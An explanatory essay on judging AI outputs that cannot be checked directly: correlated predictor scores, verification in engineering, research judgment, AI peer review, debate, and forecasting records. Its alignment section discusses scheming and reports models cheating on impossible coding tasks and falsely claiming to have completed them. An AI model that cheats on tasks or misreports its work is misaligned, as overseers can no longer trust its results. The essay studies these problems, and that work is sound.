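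| Scores used | Winner's average score | Winner's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Two with independent errors | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Two with errors correlated at 0.8 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

The difference is larger if the designer selects with the first score and uses the second only as a check. An independent second score for the winner will average about 2.7, revealing that the first score was too high, while the correlated score will be about 4.9 and seem to confirm that the candidate is exceptional.

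The Claude campaigns offer some evidence of this effect. Averaging the scores of the three predictors that Claude had used for selection gave an average precision of 0.52 on the finished designs, while averaging seven other predictors gave 0.57. Selection had already removed most designs that the first three scored poorly, so their scores were less able to distinguish among the rest. The comparison is imperfect because seven predictors may also do better than three by averaging out more noise.

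Some design programs make the problem worse by changing a protein repeatedly to raise a predictor's confidence. Liu and colleagues warn that this can produce sequences that exploit the predictor's errors and have no biological meaning. Testing these sequences with a similar predictor may give results that are far too optimistic. A more independent score should use different information. *Beyond Structure and Affinity* tried models that had learned from natural proteins to recognize features such as disordered regions. In data from Bits to Binders and an EGFR competition, some of these features were associated with success in ways that structural scores did not capture.

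### Predicted crystals

For crystals, the usual surrogate is the formation energy, the energy of a compound relative to its pure elements. Programs estimate it by approximating how the electrons behave. A compound with a negative formation energy has less energy than the separate elements, but it may still break down into other compounds.

Researchers usually count a crystal as stable if no known combination of other materials with the same composition has lower energy. Suppose the compound AB has a formation energy of −0.50 electronvolts per atom and A₃B has −0.20. A mixture of AB and pure A with the same composition as A₃B averages −0.25. A₃B is therefore 0.05 electronvolts per atom above this mixture, its most stable alternative, and the calculation predicts that it will tend to separate into AB and A.

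This calculation normally describes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero. At 1,000 °C, disorder can matter more than small differences in energy. If equal numbers of two kinds of atom can swap places at random, disorder favors the mixed form by about 0.08 electronvolts per swappable atom. The calculated energy also doesn't show how to make the crystal, whose ingredients may react to form something else first. A strict stability filter can also reject useful materials. Diamond has more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms cannot easily rearrange.

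Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, used such calculations in Google DeepMind's GNoME system and reported 2.2 million new structures, of which about 381,000 were predicted to be the most stable. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the stable structures in the laboratory. This is good evidence that GNoME can find real materials, but it does not show what share of the 381,000 could be made, because nobody has tried to make most of the others. The paper's "hit rate" of more than 80 percent is the share of candidates whose stability a more computationally demanding calculation confirmed.

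MatterGen, a Microsoft system, generates crystals with requested properties. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) asked it for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed crystals, TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals. They also noted that its tantalum and chromium atoms were disordered, unlike those in the predicted structure.

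Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, argued that this was a disordered compound known since 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. The A-Lab dispute also raised the question of whether an ordered version of a known disordered material counts as new. In either case, the stiffness measurement still tests the predicted property. But if Juelsholt is right, the experiment provides little evidence that MatterGen can invent materials.

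### Parts and engines

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and "validation" to mean checking that those equations are the right ones for the real object. Suppose a program calculates how far a metal bracket bends under a load. It divides the bracket into small pieces, and the engineer repeats the calculation with pieces half as wide, then a quarter as wide. The results are 1.600, 1.900 and 1.975 millimeters. The second change is a quarter of the first, so the results are approaching 2.000. This is good evidence that the program is solving its equations correctly.

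The engineer then hangs a weight on a real bracket, which bends 2.6 millimeters because the bolts slip. The equations assumed that the bolts would hold, and dividing the metal into smaller pieces would not have revealed the mistake. Even flawless verification would certify only that the result is correct for that model.

Failures of verification can be just as serious. In 1991 the concrete base of the Sleipner A oil platform sank in a Norwegian fjord. The designers' computer model had divided part of the structure too coarsely, so it underestimated some of the forces in the walls by almost half.

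Validation matters more when design is automated. A traditional bracket often has spare strength against loads that nobody calculated. If a program removes any metal that is unnecessary according to its model, it may remove what would have protected the bracket from a sideways knock. Tests of ordinary brackets may also be a poor guide to the unusual shapes that such programs produce.

In June 2024 the company LEAP 71 test-fired a small rocket engine designed by its software, Noyron. News reports called the engine AI-designed, although Noyron works from engineering rules and physical formulas written by people. The engine, 3D-printed from a copper alloy, burned kerosene and liquid oxygen on a test stand in Britain and worked on the first attempt. It was designed for a thrust of 5 kilonewtons, enough to lift about half a ton, and its longest firing lasted 12 seconds. These tests showed that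 the engine could start and survive the heat for that long, but a flight to orbit may require engines to run for several minutes while the whole rocket shakes.

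## Research judgments that no experiment settles

A test firing can show whether a rocket engine survives the heat, but not whether its designers should have worked on a different engine. Researchers often make judgments that no experiment can settle, such as which question to pursue, whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient, how to weigh conflicting results, and whether a concept fits what they are studying. AI systems now also make such judgments when they propose a project, review a paper or summarize a field.

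In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. Experts can agree on whether someone has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, but it can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, without being able to define what a bus looks like. The researchers worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Consulting more people doesn't help if they tend to err in the same direction.

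One example is the aether, an invisible medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it without good evidence. They had only their judgment to go on until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds.

### Replicable experiments and a wrong conclusion

Suppose an AI system writes a paper claiming that a new training method makes chatbots more honest. The system asks a chatbot 1,000 factual questions and counts every true answer as an honest one. Before training, the chatbot knows 600 of the answers and truthfully states 540 of them (90 percent). After training, it knows 800 and truthfully states 640 of them (80 percent). It gets all the other questions wrong both times.

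The score rises from 54 to 64 percent, and every laboratory that repeats the experiment gets the same result. But the score rises only because the chatbot has learned more facts. The chatbot has become less honest, and now hides the truth on 20 percent of the questions it could answer, up from 10 percent.

The mistake is to conclude that a chatbot is more honest because it gives more true answers. Rerunning the code or using new questions would not reveal this mistake. A reader who notices it can propose a better experiment that first establishes what the chatbot knows, but someone would still have to judge whether the new test captures honesty, since a chatbot can also mislead people with true statements.

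Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, call this flaw a measurement mismatch and test whether AI systems can recognize it and seven other types of flaw. They took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers, inserted one flaw into a copy of each, typically changing only 2 percent of the text, and asked the systems which version was sounder. Each pair was presented in both orders. Claude Opus 5 chose the original both times for 77.9 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing. The older Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original 66 percent of the time, but did so in both orders for only 43 percent of pairs.

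The models often preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific or closer to common practice. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that were easy for several models, which makes the test harder than everyday reviewing in one respect. They estimate that about 14 percent of the pairs are invalid. The test has an answer key only because they inserted the flaws themselves.

### Carlsmith's case for starting with checkable research

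Much of the debate about these judgments concerns alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a score improved, and they can evaluate normal science with experiments and mathematics. They can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or speculation about the distant future, only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith thinks people have evaluated normal science fairly well and conceptual research poorly, since disagreements about conceptual research tend to persist.

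Much alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved in other ways. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what dangers a future system might pose before anyone can test for them.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical work first, because people can check it better than conceptual work. Automated researchers could then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for evaluating research, and people could apply the best methods to conceptual work. One experiment might keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reproduce those results. Another might plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them.

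One objection is that ordinary science also rests on conceptual judgment. Biologists have to decide what a result means and which experiment to run next. If people can't check an AI system's conceptual judgments, it is unclear how they could check its work in biology.

Carlsmith accepts that normal science involves interpretation, but replies that rival interpretations usually make different predictions, which researchers can test. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how people can evaluate it, not on how much conceptual thinking went into it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it doesn't count as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions. The same idea would count if people had to act on it before any test was possible.

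This reply explains how physics can progress despite frequent misjudgments. It works less well for the choice of questions, because a question nobody pursues produces no results that could show it was important. Someone also has to think of a rival interpretation before anyone can test it, as the honesty example shows. And Carlsmith acknowledges that even a safety case for an AI system that does alignment research would be partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

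### How sound results can produce false confidence

Bowkis and colleagues focus on that last step. They imagine AI systems doing more and more of the research on whether the next, more capable system is safe. Their argument has five premises:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal.
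2. Nobody can safely measure this directly by giving a powerful system the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, judge how relevant each one is, and combine the results. These are fuzzy tasks.
3. People make systematic errors on such tasks, and so will AI systems that learn from people's judgments.
4. The AI systems' errors will be harder to find. Training for human approval leaves the errors that people miss, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, produce more research than people can read, and use arguments that people can't follow.
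5. In most fields, later failures expose such errors. Here, the first clear failure could be a catastrophe.

They conclude that a convincing but wrong assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system, even if no AI had tried to sabotage the research.

The assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that a system is safe and state their uncertainty correctly. If all ten depend on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do, and that theory is wrong, they fail together. Someone who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

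The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the direct evidence for the third and fourth is thinner. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. These results show that AI systems make serious mistakes, but because researchers caught these ones, the results don't show how many go unnoticed. Unfamiliar mistakes might also be easier to spot in some cases. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the system being tested that it is in a test. A person who looked at the file name would probably see the problem.

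The two sides disagree most about how far evidence from safe tests generalizes. Carlsmith points out that someone who knows Bob well can hand him a knife for the first time and be confident that he won't stab anyone. This fairly answers the claim that only a direct test is enough. But people also know a lot about how humans behave with knives, and they have no comparable experience of AI systems that could seize power. Judging whether a system's past behavior is a good guide to its future behavior is itself a fuzzy task.

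### Pooling judgments that share errors

A natural remedy for unreliable judgment is to have many reviewers vote. Suppose nine reviewers decide whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 percent of the time, and when all nine agree, they are wrong in only about one case in 2,000. With 99 such reviewers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

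Now suppose 20 percent of papers have a feature that misleads every reviewer. On the other 80 percent, the reviewers err independently and each is right 87.5 percent of the time. Each reviewer is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but the majority is right only about 80 percent of the time, and adding reviewers can't raise that above 80 percent. When all nine agree, they are wrong 45 percent of the time, because at least one reviewer dissents on most of the other papers.

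Statisticians summarize this loss with an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the example *ρ* is about 0.58, so the nine reviewers provide roughly as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

AI judges have similar problems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, about the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time.

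Better models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered legal questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions.

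Researchers can calculate such correlations only if they know which judgments are wrong. All three studies had answer keys, but nobody has one for whether a new theory deserves ten years of work. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find shared errors. For research judgments, those examples would have to come from questions already settled, and errors on these may differ from errors on open questions.

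### AI and human reviewers of research

Scientists already pool judgments through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before publication. The results depend heavily on who those researchers are. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer that often disagrees with a human verdict may therefore be no worse than a second human reviewer.

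*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared individual criticisms instead of verdicts. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. A criticism counted as fully useful if it was correct, significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully useful criticisms |
|---|---|---|
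| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but raised more significant points. They were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have helped them leave out trivial ones, while the human reviewers had no limit. The scientists' ratings used to judge the criticisms are also uncertain. Two scientists rating the same criticism agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on its significance, which they rated on a three-level scale.

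About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and most of these were correct, so a single AI reviewer can add useful criticisms to a human panel's. A panel of only AI reviewers would be less varied. Kim and colleagues found that 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. The AI reviewers also had 16 recurring weaknesses, such as not knowing a subfield's conventions and losing track of material in long supplements.

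*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The AI scores were also higher, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for humans. When a language model rewrote papers without improving the science, the AI scores rose by 0.45 points. This is already a practical problem, since AI generated 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large AI conference.

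Researchers who receive AI reviews often find them useful. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labeled AI review, for less than $1 per paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which respondents rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues. Among the reviewers and committee members, 49 percent agreed that the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught. The survey was voluntary and measured opinions of the reviews, not whether they led to better decisions.

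AI reviewers may be least reliable on AI-written papers. In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) submitted 37 such papers to automated reviewers, which accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59 percent of their evaluations. The experts knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter.

### Debate

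In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Supporters hope that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still choose correctly.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report experiments with 507 people, using questions about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy did not improve.

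That is a real gain, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. AI judges benefited less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed a verdict, copies in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than copies in an incorrect minority.

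Every question had a known answer, because the researchers needed one to score the judges. A debate about whether a concept is useful may have no false statement to expose, and both sides could argue well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites a study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best in that study, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

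### Breaking a judgment into parts

Another approach is to split a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) cites an early success in which an AI system summarized books section by section and then combined the summaries.

Splitting a task into parts can fail if the parts leave out the original question. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a recent experiment in which splitting up tasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The parts covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Researchers could measure this failure only on conversations for which they already had a verdict.

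The honesty paper could pass a review split into parts without any reviewer asking whether true answers measure honesty. One reviewer could confirm that the questions were clear, another that the counts were right, and a third that the statistics were sound. If someone did ask whether true answers measure honesty, that question would be as fuzzy as the original judgment. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers would still have to recombine the parts, and that current methods have no good way to allow for errors the parts share.

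### Training on checkable tasks

AI developers also hope that training on tasks with reliable checks, such as math and programming, will improve judgment elsewhere. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training with a verifier, which rewards correct answers, and training with a reward model, which scores answers using learned preferences. Training on chat prompts with a reward model improved math almost as much as training on math with a verifier. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Progress on open-ended tasks leveled off with a verifier, and further gains required a reward model.

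The experiment used short exchanges without extended reasoning, so other kinds of training may transfer better. The math and programming tests had known answers, but the open-ended tests did not and were scored by AI judges. Higher scores on the open-ended tests could mean better judgment, or only answers that the judges preferred. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that standard benchmarks contain few fuzzy tasks because such tasks are hard to grade, so those benchmarks don't help much either.

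Carlsmith suggests training a system on easy problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still grade. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on problems nobody can grade. Bowkis and colleagues object that a substitute task can have the same flaws as the tests it is based on. For example, a system trained to predict the results of the honesty test above would learn to predict how many true answers a chatbot gives.

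One proposal is to test AI systems on research projects that people finished after the systems' training data ends. A system would receive the notes and code from partway through a project, and evaluators could compare its decisions about what to do next with what the researchers later found. This would test research judgment on problems whose answers the system has not seen. But people managed to solve all of these problems, and a system that makes good decisions on them may still make bad ones on problems nobody has solved.

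## Track records for forecasts and strategic advice

Forecasts are easier to assess than most research judgments because their outcomes eventually become known. If an AI system puts the chance of a recession next year at 30 percent, it cannot give a checker evidence that confirms the figure today. But a user can compare the system's earlier forecasts with what happened.

A track record gives a reason to trust the producer rather than a particular output. It supports all of the producer's new forecasts, including those that will turn out to be wrong, whereas a certificate supports a single answer, no matter who supplied it. A track record is useful only if the producer still works as it did when it earned the record and the new questions resemble the old ones.

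### Scoring probabilities

A recession would not prove the 30 percent forecast wrong, since events with that probability should happen three times in ten. Users therefore need a score that they can average over many forecasts. The most common is the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define it as

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1.

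The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70 percent chance and reports 70 percent, the expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Reporting 90 percent raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100 percent raises it to 0.30. In general, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

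The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. A rule that counts how often the forecaster's favored outcome happens is not strictly proper, because it gives the same credit for a report of 51 percent as for one of 99 percent.

Forecasters are calibrated if events to which they give 30 percent happen 30 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives 10 percent on 50 of the days, 5 of which are wet, and 50 percent on the other 50, 25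 of which are wet. The second forecaster is also calibrated but discriminates better, and so has a lower (better) Brier score, 0.17 compared with 0.21.

Calibration alone can favor the less useful forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, including the eventual pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the others. This forecaster looks badly calibrated because one of the five favorites won, a rate of 20 percent rather than 10. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, with 0.0085 for the informed forecaster and 0.0099 for the other.

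### How many forecasts a record needs

To compare two forecasters fairly, a user can give them the same questions and subtract one's Brier score from the other's on each question. Suppose the true average gap is 0.02. By the formula above, this is what a forecaster loses by being 14 percentage points off on every question. Suppose also that the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15. The number of independent questions needed to detect the gap is about

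((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. At one question a week, the test would take eight and a half years. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions.

Related questions provide less information than independent ones, because one surprise can decide many of them. If the questions come in groups of ten, and differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of questions rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,235.

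Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) shows how little a small set of related forecasts can establish. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Their average Brier score on 16 US Senate races was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for prices on the betting site Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. With the same standard deviation as before, a gap would have to be about 0.105, seven times the observed gap, to be reliably detected in 16 independent races. These races were not independent, because a shift in the national mood affects all of them at once.

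Contests can also reward dishonest forecasts on related questions. If the answers to 100 questions all depend on which party wins an evenly matched election, a forecaster who reports 50 percent on each will score 0.25, where lower is better. One who answers as if a particular party were certain to win has a much worse expected score, 0.5, but also has an even chance of a perfect score and first place. A user who hires the winner of a single contest may therefore be hiring someone who gambled and got lucky. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods.

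### AI and expert forecasters in 2026

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' political and economic predictions in the 1980s and found that specialists did little better than chance. Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the specialists still did much better than undergraduates. Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who have become the usual standard of comparison for AI systems.

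ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms and half from databases of things like share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41 percent of the time.

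ForecastBench converts an average Brier score *B* into an index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), so higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that in autumn 2026 the typical superforecaster scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. The gap between the top two is about 0.0006 in Brier score. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, detecting it would take roughly 450,000 independent questions.

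The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have since answered different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that AI developers now know where the database questions come from and can train for them.

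On questions from prediction platforms, AI systems can see a recent market price, as the superforecasters could. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting this price would have earned an index of 70.93 in August. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. A food bank that wants to know whether its main supplier will cut donations has no market price to give a model, so it can't count on the accuracy that models show on the benchmark.

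Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more direct comparison in which AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same new questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots. It selects the ten best bots using other questions, so that luck on the shared questions doesn't affect the selection. The results below are in Metaculus's points, where zero means the teams did equally well and a negative number means the Pros did better.

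| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The spring comparison used 99 questions, and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better or somewhat worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap was also far from statistically significant. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

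The two comparisons are good evidence that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. That level of accuracy is still far from certainty. Harford explains that a forecaster could get the superforecasters' score by giving a probability of 68.9 percent to everything that happened.

### Tests on past events

Live tournaments are slow, so developers often use backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened, supposedly using only information from before an earlier cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways answers leak into these tests.

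Sometimes the choice of questions reveals the answer. In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a reasonable question. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system given the question in a 2025 backtest can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not be known until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one dataset and 10 percent in another had this kind of flaw. Developers can avoid it by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by the time of the test.

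Search tools leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. Even if every page had the correct date, the search engine's ranking could have reflected later events.

The system may also have information from after its stated knowledge cutoff. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it responded that it did not know when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because the press had already discussed a possible November meeting.

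Because of these flaws, a good backtest score could reflect either foresight or leaked answers, and a user usually can't tell which. The flaws don't prove that any particular system is a poor forecaster. Forecasts that the producer published before the events are much better evidence, provided it published all of them and not just the successes.

### Long-range forecasts

Today's AI systems cannot have a track record on 25-year forecasts. Forecasts that a model made now could not be scored until 2051, long after newer models had replaced it. Users therefore have to infer a model's long-range skill from its short-range results.

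The best direct evidence comes from studying human forecasters. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. Expertise can therefore help with forecasting some slow developments, but success on one subject is a poor guide to accuracy on others.

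Old predictions are of limited use for studying this question. Open Philanthropy notes that many are too vague to score, and that even precise ones may be impossible to check if the agency that measured the relevant quantity stops doing so.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about risks to humanity, including many questions about the distant future. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate overall. With so few questions, the study could easily have missed a gap of 0.06 in Brier score. Equal records on three-year questions also don't show whom to believe when the two groups disagree about a danger decades away.

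### Consistency checks

A program can check long-range forecasts for contradictions immediately by putting several related questions to a forecaster, because probabilities have to obey certain rules. If an AI system gives a 60 percent chance that a country will have nuclear weapons by 2050 and a 50 percent chance that it won't, at least one figure is wrong. Anyone who relied on both would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the country has the weapons by then and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost $1.10 together and pay exactly $1 in either case, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents.

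The rules for conditional forecasts are more demanding. A 50 percent chance of a drought, and a 40 percent chance of a famine if there is a drought, imply a 20 percent chance of both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found a strong correlation between how well AI systems followed rules of this kind and their Brier scores.

A contradiction proves that a set of forecasts contains an error, and anyone can confirm it without waiting for the outcomes. The absence of contradictions proves much less. If one system gives nuclear weapons a 90 percent chance and their absence 10 percent, and another gives the opposite figures, both are consistent but at least one is badly wrong. The correlation between consistency and accuracy could also weaken if developers trained systems to pass the checks, because a system can remove its contradictions without learning anything about the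 world.

### Why advice is harder to score

A forecast about one event can be checked once the outcome is known, but strategic advice implicitly compares at least two courses of action, and people can take only one. Suppose an AI system advises the food bank to stay in its present building, and a year later the food bank has handed out 5 percent more meals. Nobody can observe how many it would have handed out if it had moved to the warehouse. The advice might have helped, or moving might have increased the number of meals by 20 percent.

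Acting on a warning can also prevent the event it predicted. If the system warns that the main supplier will probably cut its donations, the director may negotiate a new agreement that maintains them. The warning would then worsen the system's Brier score even though it was good advice.

Good decisions can also turn out badly. Suppose ordinary advice leads to success half the time and a better adviser's leads to success 60 percent of the time. Even if everyone agreed on what counts as success and knew the ordinary rate exactly, confirming the difference by the same statistical standards as before would take about 194 independent decisions. An organization that makes four major decisions a year would need about 48 years.

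An adviser can make its reasoning easier to check by attaching forecasts to each option, such as a 70 percent chance that the food bank will provide more meals if it moves. These forecasts are conditional, so only those for the chosen option can be checked against what happens. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute's experts expected steady improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

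Even a correct conditional forecast can lead to bad advice. Alexander gives the example of a forecast that the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. The forecast may be correct because a bad economy makes voters turn to the Democrats, not because the Democrats harm the economy. A decision-maker needs to know what a choice would cause, but a conditional forecast also reflects whatever led to the choice.

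### Decision markets

In a decision market, people trade on what will happen under each option, and decision-makers use the prices to choose. If they reject an option, the market cancels the trades on it and refunds the money. Nobody sees what would have happened under the rejected option, so the forecasts about it can't be checked.

Suppose a company's shares will be worth $100 under its current chief executive if the company is sound and $60 if it has hidden problems, and traders consider the two cases equally likely. A new chief executive would add $5 to the value in the first case and $10 in the second. The directors know which case is true, and traders expect them to replace the chief executive only if there are problems. Shares should then trade at $70 conditional on a replacement and at $100 conditional on the current chief executive staying. These prices seem to show that a replacement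 would lower the share value by $30, although it would raise the value in both cases.

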